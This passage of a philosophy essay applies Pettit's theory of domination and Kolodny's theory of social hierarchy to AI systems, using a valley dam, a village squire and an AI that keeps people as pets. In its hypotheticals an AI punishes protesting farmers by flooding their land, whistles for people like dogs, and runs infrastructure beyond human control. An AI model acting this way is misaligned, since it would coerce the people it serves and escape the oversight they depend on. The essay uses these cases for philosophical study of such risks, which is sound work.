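The AI is even less like a climate because it can consider reasons. If letters can change its mind, the farmers have a reason to plead, and those who plead well may do better than their neighbours. If it understands the letters but always disregards them, it resembles the tutor whose refusal is a wall of brass, since it is still refusing the farmers, which a river cannot do. An AI would be like a river in this respect only if it could not take in what farmers told it, and such a system would probably be unable to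 anticipate their protests.

The possibility of change is easy to misjudge. No human being could have spared the farms in the flood, at the fixed gate or under the AI, and people might conclude that all three outcomes were equally inevitable. But the AI could have opened the gate on the other bank that night. It is beyond human control, but what happens in the valley is not beyond anyone's control if the AI counts as an agent. (If an engineer could still override it, the farmers would depend on her as well.)

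The AI can anticipate, understand and do otherwise, and is therefore much closer to the operator than to the flood. The farmers can complain about the people who made it, but its human origin does little to show that the farmers have a master. The comparison with a climate fits a system that only forecasts rainfall and moves gates, without representing farmers at all. It fits less well the more the system treats farmers as opponents and takes their next move into account.

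A superintelligence that knew farmers lived in a valley, could have spared them and let the valley flood anyway would not be a force of nature, even if it was indifferent to them. Someone might object that it would be too powerful to treat people as opponents. People who build a dam do not study the ants in the valley to head off resistance, and to the ants the rising water might as well be a natural flood. Pettit could agree if the AI hadn't noticed that anyone lived there, because he thinks a dominator must know of its power, but a superintelligence is unlikely to overlook a valley full of farmers.

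### Obstacles that limit and obstacles that impose a will

Pettit distinguishes obstacles that reduce what people can do from control by another agent. He first said that obstacles such as illness "condition" a person's freedom, while another agent's control "compromises" it. He later called these "vitiating" and "invading" freedom. A farmer whose field is under three feet of water cannot choose between planting wheat and barley, so there is no such choice for anyone to control.

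The flood and the fixed gate merely limit the farmers, while the operator imposes her will on them, as does the AI if it meets the conditions for agency. The water is equally deep in every valley, but the valleys differ in whether someone could choose to keep it off the fields.

The AI may also impose its will on choices that have nothing to do with water. Farmers who know that it floods the land of people who organise protests can still hold a meeting, but they are safe only if the AI allows it. Farmers under the fixed gate don't face this threat, because the gate cannot punish them for what they say about it, even though it may ruin them.

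An obstacle that limits people can also expose them to someone else's will. Pettit calls some limits doubly objectionable because they make domination easier. For example, after an ordinary flood a farmer may have to borrow from the only lender in the valley, who can then dictate how she lives. Rousseau's claim that dependence on things does not harm freedom takes too little account of such cases.

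David James reads Rousseau differently. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rousseau and German Idealism*, he thinks Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* describes people coming to depend on one another in a way "mediated by dependence on things". This fits the settlers at Hayek's oasis well, since the owner of the spring had power over them only because they needed water. It also means an AI might put people in each other's power without wanting power over anybody. If it took most of the farmland for its own purposes and ignored everyone who had lived there, whoever owned the remaining land could charge whatever they liked for it.

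### Losing control without gaining a master

Suppose mechanisms like the fixed gate run a whole country's dams, power stations and food supply. The people who built them are dead, nobody can reset them, and they contain no representation of the people they affect. On Pettit's definition, these mechanisms do not dominate anyone. People could still be much worse off than they would be under some masters. A gate that floods sixty farms every year does more damage than an operator who could flood them and never does. The farmers might reasonably prefer to live below the operator's dam, and Pettit accepts that people may care about other values besides non-domination.

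People in this country would also find it harder to protect themselves from one another, because a free society needs some control over things to prevent domination by people. Pettit says the state should try to ensure that poor health or a lack of resources or information does not put the basic liberties out of anyone's reach, and that it should protect people from the control of others. A government that cannot reset the gates cannot do much about the harvests they destroy. It will then have many ruined farmers to protect from lenders and landowners, and less food and money to do it with.

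The loss can become permanent if people forget how to do what the mechanisms do for them. Rousseau complains about children whose tutors direct their every step. Such a child has no reason to learn the signs of rain, because he knows his tutor is watching the clouds. The engineers' grandchildren, who have never had to manage a river, might not be able to do it even if one of the gates broke and they had the chance.

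They would also lack what Neuhouser calls subjective freedom, since the rules that shaped their lives would not express anything they willed. Nobody would have taken this freedom in order to rule them or be enjoying it in their place. If Hatch is right, better rules would not restore it, because these people would still be unable to decide together.

Pettit is right that people can live freely without controlling many things, such as changes in their language. Losing control is grave when it affects what people need to exercise their basic liberties and they could have kept control without an unreasonable burden. Bad weather may meet the first condition, but it has never met the second, because nobody has ever been able to stop the rain. If people who once ran their own dams let them pass beyond anyone's control, that loss meets both conditions.

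Whether an AI system is really beyond human control affects what the people living under it should do. Rousseau wanted children to stop struggling against necessity because the struggle only makes them unhappy. That advice makes sense for rain, but not for a gate that an engineer could still learn to reset. Rousseau's child accepts that there is no cake left only if he believes it, and he can check the cupboard. But people living under an AI system may be unable to tell whether it is beyond control, and anyone who secretly controlled it would want them to think it was.

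## Inferiority to something that is not a person

A farmer may resent living in a valley where an AI gives the orders and people follow them, even if it has never flooded her fields. Her complaint would be that she ranks below it. Niko Kolodny thinks much of what republicans dislike about domination is really social hierarchy, and he has a detailed theory of what it is to rank below someone. On that theory her complaint makes no sense, because only a natural person, an individual human being, can be anyone's superior.

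### How one person comes to stand below another

Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that everyone has a claim against standing below another person in a social hierarchy. Wilson (2024) explains in a review of the same title that hierarchies consist of inequalities of power, authority and regard.

A squire and his tenant in an old English village might differ in all these ways. The squire can evict the tenant, so he has power over him. The squire can get the constable to chase poachers and the vicar to change the time of the service. The tenant can't get either man to do anything, so the squire has greater power than the tenant. When the squire tells the tenant to mend a fence, the tenant does it out of habit, without thinking about eviction. Kolodny calls this settled, habitual power authority, whether or not the squire has a right to it. The villagers take off their hats to the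 squire, and the shopkeeper serves him first. He enjoys greater regard, which covers respect, courtesy and other people's willingness to serve his interests. Kolodny objects to unequal regard only when it is unmerited.

Inequalities like these are everywhere, and Kolodny thinks most of them are harmless because something tempers them. Icardi gives the examples of flight attendants, whose power over passengers ends when the plane lands, and teachers, who can tell students to do only certain things. It also helps if the encounter is brief, if the weaker party can easily leave, or if the two people are equals in some other recognised relationship. The tenant would have less to complain about if he could rent from somebody else, or if he and the squire each had one vote on the parish council.

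Few of these factors apply to the state, whose power is vast and almost impossible to escape. Kolodny therefore adds others. Officials' power must have an impersonal justification, and they must have no more discretion than that justification requires. Their decisions must apply to themselves too, and citizens must have equal opportunity to influence what they do. Equal influence is not enough by itself. Sharp (2023) points out in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* that a bondsman who helps a million others choose their next master is still in servitude. Sharp takes Kolodny to rely on several of these factors together.

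### Why only natural persons

Kolodny limits relations of inferiority to natural persons who deal with each other or at least belong to the same society. He reasons that a hierarchy ranks its members, so it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body. Pettit quotes and accepts this reasoning. Similarly, a runner can be slower than another runner but not than the national athletics federation.

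Kolodny repeated the restriction in 2025, in a reply to Sofia Alexandratos, who had criticised his view of people for being too individualistic. He wrote that even if companies and states could have claims of their own, claims against inferiority would have to belong to natural individuals, because only they can be superior or inferior to each other. He called this "plausible in itself" and did not argue for it further.

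The restriction to persons excludes a lot. Suppose a land company buys the village from the squire. The company can evict the tenant, and the constable does more for the company than for the tenant. The tenant obeys its notices out of habit, and the shopkeeper fills its orders before his. All the inequalities remain, but on Kolodny's view the tenant is not inferior to the company, because it is not a person.

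The tenant may still be below the company's directors. Kolodny writes that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and citizens can be inferior to those people. Sharp describes the principle that extends this to longer chains of command. If one body controls how another uses its power over someone, that person is subordinate to the controlling body. Wilson takes this to mean that the person is subordinate to the people who make up that body. The restriction is therefore only a small problem for Kolodny's view so long as people run the organisation.

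The restriction also makes Kolodny's political problem easier to solve. A democratic state is far more powerful than any of its citizens, so if they could be inferior to the state itself, it is hard to see how they could avoid being so. Kolodny's solution leaves the state's power in place but ensures that no individual holds it as a superior. But he might have solved the problem without the restriction, by arguing that citizens who control a state as equals are not below it. The restriction's convenience is therefore only weak evidence for it.

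Kolodny also suggests, in a passage that Pettit quotes, that people's dislike of subordination is a legacy of the pecking orders of other social animals, transformed by symbols and self-consciousness. This gives some support to restricting inferiority to relations between people, since hens compete for rank with other hens and not with the farmer. But the origin of a concern does not settle what it properly applies to, since fear of heights, for example, presumably evolved among cliffs and trees but is just as sensible on a scaffold.

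### Pettit's three contrasts

Pettit uses the word "subordination" for what Kolodny calls inferiority, and contrasts it with domination in three ways.

First, a person can be subordinate even to someone who has no power to interfere in their choices. The tenant could be subordinate to such a squire because the squire has influence over the constable, or because people take off their hats to the squire.

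Pettit's second contrast is that subordination, unlike domination, depends on what people think and feel, because the stronger party must use or welcome its advantage or the weaker party must submit to it. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that Torvald could end Nora's subordination by being entirely goodwilled and regretting his power, but that only a change in the law or the culture behind that power could end his domination of her. He also finds it awkward that, on Kolodny's view, the weak are partly to blame for their own subordination if they are not defiant.

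Pettit may exaggerate this contrast. According to Valliere, in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, Kolodny thinks that people who discovered a hidden relation of inferiority would at least sometimes complain about what had gone on before they found out. Kolodny's condition that the stronger party exercises its power does not obviously require the weaker party to notice, and Pettit says only that "presumably" it does.

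The third contrast is about when domination and inferiority are clearly objectionable. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it threatens someone's basic liberties, whereas Kolodny thinks the answer for inferiority depends on whether anything tempers the inequality. If a neighbour has power over someone's basic liberties for a single afternoon, that is serious for Pettit, but for Kolodny it is less objectionable because it is so brief.

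These differences would matter for AI even if Kolodny dropped his restriction. Icardi cites an example from the philosopher Matthew Kramer, in which a gentle giant could do whatever he liked to a community but has no wish to interfere with it, and goes to live on a nearby hill. Republicans generally say that the giant dominates the community. Kolodny denies that its members are the giant's inferiors, because the giant does not exercise his power. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that moved its machines to the Moon and left people alone might still dominate them, but it would not be their superior.

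### From collectives to machines

If only natural persons can be superiors, the conclusion about AI follows quickly.

1. Someone is in a relation of inferiority only if they rank below another natural person.
2. An AI system is not a natural person.
3. So nobody is inferior to an AI system, however much power it has over them and however much they defer to it.

Sparks and Jayaram relied on a similar thought when they argued that automating official decisions adds no hierarchy.

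The first premise has less support for AI systems than for companies and states. Kolodny says it is a category mistake to rank an individual below a collective, but an AI system need not be a collective. He also says it makes little sense to call someone inferior to an "artificial person", but that phrase traditionally means a state or a corporation. A few cases help to show whether his reason extends to a single machine with goals of its own.

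The restriction gives a plausible result for companies. If a furniture company could dismiss a packer for speaking at a public meeting, she might feel that she ranks below the directors when she passes their private dining room, but it would be odd for her to feel that she ranks below the company itself.

Many believers call God their lord, kneel in prayer, and sincerely think they stand far below God. If this is a category mistake, it is a very common one. Kolodny could agree that God ranks above them and say that they have no complaint because God merits the higher regard. This seems a better explanation than the claim that nobody can rank below a being who is not a natural person. But meriting higher regard does not excuse the inequality of power, so Sparrow's argument about friendly AI could also apply to God.

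### People as pets

Marvin Minsky's remark that computers might keep people as pets raises a question about status as well as power. An owner decides when her dog goes out, gives it orders and eats before it does. Yet if she treats it well, few people think the dog is wronged by its lower rank. The usual explanation is that a dog is not a person and has no claim to be its owner's equal.

Suppose a dog's owner kept a man the way she keeps her dog, with good food, long walks and a kind voice. This would be one of the clearest imaginable cases of inferiority. The owner is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the man, who has a claim to equal standing that the dog lacks. He would still be a person with that claim if an AI kept him in the same way.

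Kolodny recognises separate claims against invasion of one's body and to the means of a fulfilling life, so he can object to much of what the AI does, including keeping the man on a lead and locking him in. But suppose the man may go where he likes and has everything he needs, yet still comes when the AI whistles. Kolodny would have to say that the man is inferior to nobody. Many people will find this hard to accept, because the complaint seems to depend much more on who is at the bottom of the relationship than on who is at the top.

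A defender of the restriction could reply that an owner who whistles for a man insults him, and that a machine can't insult anyone. The claim about machines is plausible if the machine has no attitudes towards people, but less plausible if it is an AI that understands what it means to treat a man as a dog and does it anyway.

### An AI that people admire

People can defer to an AI without being controlled by it. They might ask it whom to marry, follow its advice out of habit and lower their voices when it speaks. If it is wiser than they are, much of this regard is merited, and Kolodny would not object to it even between human beings. But suppose that in a drought the town supplies water to the AI's cooling system before its own households, purely out of reverence. Kolodny can say that the households have a claim to the water, but he can't say that the town has placed them below a machine.

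One point in favour of his view is that people can show great respect to a thing without ranking below it, as when soldiers salute a flag or drivers give way to a hearse. But the things that Kolodny says turn an inequality into a relation of inferiority include the stronger party's welcoming its advantage, exploiting it or wanting others to submit. An AI with goals might do all of these, whereas a flag cannot do any of them. That difference could explain, without mentioning natural persons, why nobody is inferior to a flag.

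This explanation creates a problem for Kolodny, because a company can also exploit its staff's deference, for example by making them stand every morning for the company song. If the ability to exploit deference is what matters, companies may be superiors too.

### An AI that has become a person

An AI might one day be a person in the moral sense, with experiences, plans and an understanding of what others owe it. Suppose such an AI owned the village and the tenant took off his hat to it. There would be no collective to compare him with, and it would seem arbitrary to deny that he was the AI's inferior merely because people had built it. Conversely, if people owned such an AI, it would have the same complaint that slaves had.

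Such an AI might also claim to be superior to people. Philosophers have discussed a similar possibility, asking whether people given far greater minds by drugs or genetic changes would have a higher moral status than others. This would mean that they mattered more, or had stronger protection against harm, because of the kind of beings they were.

Allen Buchanan argues against this in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009). He thinks a person's status depends on passing a threshold, roughly the ability to understand and act on reasons. Everyone above the threshold has the same status, just as candidates who score 85 and 95 per cent on a driving test have both passed. Buchanan accepts that people of equal status may have different rights if some can competently do things that others can't. He is more worried that enhanced people would treat everyone else as lesser beings than that everyone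 else would actually be lesser.

Jeff McMahan takes the possibility more seriously in "Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement" (2009). He reasons that if certain mental capacities raise people above animals, even higher capacities might raise other beings above people. It might then be permissible to sacrifice a person for such a being in circumstances where it would be wrong to sacrifice one person for another. Buchanan can reply that nobody has said what the threshold above personhood would be. Nicholas Agar thinks this proves little, because beings below a threshold may be unable to describe it, just as a sheep cannot say what makes a person different from a sheep.

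If Buchanan is right, people ruled by an AI person could make the ordinary complaint that they stand below an equal. If McMahan's possibility is real, the AI might deserve greater regard, and nobody could object to that part of the hierarchy. But that wouldn't by itself entitle the AI to rule. Most people think a baby matters more than a sheepdog, but nobody concludes that the baby should give the dog orders. People ruled by such an AI would also have every capacity that makes it wrong to put them below another human being.

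### Whether the restriction is a stipulation

One might conclude from these cases that Kolodny simply reserves the word "inferiority" for relations between human beings. His main argument for claims against inferiority is that familiar convictions, such as that discrimination and corruption are wrong, cannot be fully explained without such claims. This method does not settle the question of AI rulers, because these convictions are all about how people treat one another.

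Sharp finds the argument powerful but complains that Kolodny gives no deeper reason why people have claims against inferiority. Claims to have one's situation improved rest on recognisable interests, such as the interest in a flourishing life, but Kolodny names no interest that supports claims against inferiority. Sharp says he doesn't know what the deeper reason would be, but mentions two possibilities: the damage that hierarchies do to people's agency and flourishing, and the respect that agents are owed.

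These possibilities have different consequences for machines. If hierarchy is bad because it damages people, researchers could test whether people who defer to an AI become as timid and discouraged as those who defer to a squire. If it is bad because people fail to give each other the respect they owe, an AI that is not a person might owe nobody respect, in which case the restriction would be right to exclude it. The restriction would still be wrong to exclude an AI that is a person. Until someone settles why hierarchy is bad, Kolodny has an argument of sorts for excluding collectives, but only an intuition for excluding individual machines. That intuition is strong for a points formula but weak for the AI that whistles for the man.

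### Human standing and self-rule

People who accept the restriction may still feel that humanity would lose its standing under an AI. Kolodny insists that an objection to a social structure must ultimately be some individual's objection on their own behalf. On this view, they would have to explain what any particular person would lose, not only what the species would lose.

The inferiority at issue can't be merely that a machine is better at something. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, and today no human player can compete with the best programs. People still play for the world title, and the champion has the same rank among players as before. The belief that humans ought to be the most capable or important beings seems to rest on intuition and perhaps pride.

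A complaint about losing self-rule has better support. Kolodny describes one kind of freedom as having no master, and says that a solitary hermit has it. If a single AI ruled everyone alike, and an AI could not be a master in this sense, its subjects would have this kind of freedom too. But the hermit makes his own decisions, while the AI's subjects might decide very little, alone or together. Cordelli and readers of Rousseau have given reasons to think this is a serious loss even when nobody is better placed than anyone else.

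Wilson suggests another reason. Kolodny values equal relationships mainly because they prevent hierarchy. Wilson thinks people may also have a claim to the relationships themselves, partly because vulnerable people need continuing assurance that others will not try to subordinate them. Wilson also thinks that sharing power may be part of being equals. If so, citizens who no longer govern anything together have lost part of their equality, even though none of them has risen above the rest. This argument concerns people's relations with each other, so it does not show that anyone is inferior to the machine.

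### Below the people whom the AI favours

An AI can also make some people inferior to others, and Kolodny can accept this without changing his theory. He already holds that citizens may be inferior to the officials who act for the state, or to fellow citizens whom the state favours. In his reply to Alexandratos, he applies the same reasoning to the material and symbolic frameworks in which people live. Some people may have more opportunity than others to influence a framework, which gives them power over everyone it affects. Even if everybody is equally powerless to influence a framework, it may still leave some people with more power, authority or regard than others.

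Suppose the AI that runs a town's water also sends out the town's repair crews and police. If the mayor can change the AI's priorities, the townspeople may be below the mayor, much as the tenant was below the squire. If the townspeople have equal influence over how the mayor uses the AI, that tempers the inequality.

Now suppose that nobody can change the system's priorities, and that it always sends help to the riverside before the hill. A riverside family with a burst pipe gets a crew within the hour, while a family on the hill waits days. Burglars learn to avoid the riverside, and shopkeepers give its residents credit more readily. The riverside families did not ask for this advantage. But once they use it, or the hill families start deferring to them, the hill families have human superiors, even though no human controls the system.

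The remedy would be for the AI to give everyone equal consideration, as Kolodny requires of a state. If it took calls in the order they arrived, a family might wait until Thursday one month and get help at once the next, but neither part of town would rank above the other. Sending help first to the people in greatest danger would be just as harmless, because their advantage would have an impersonal reason and would last only as long as the danger.

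This complaint no longer applies if an AI that nobody controls treats everybody alike. For Kolodny, people who are subject to a state are subject to the other people who run it, but nobody would run this AI. The families on the hill and by the river might both be dominated, and might both miss deciding things for themselves, but on his theory neither would be inferior to another person.
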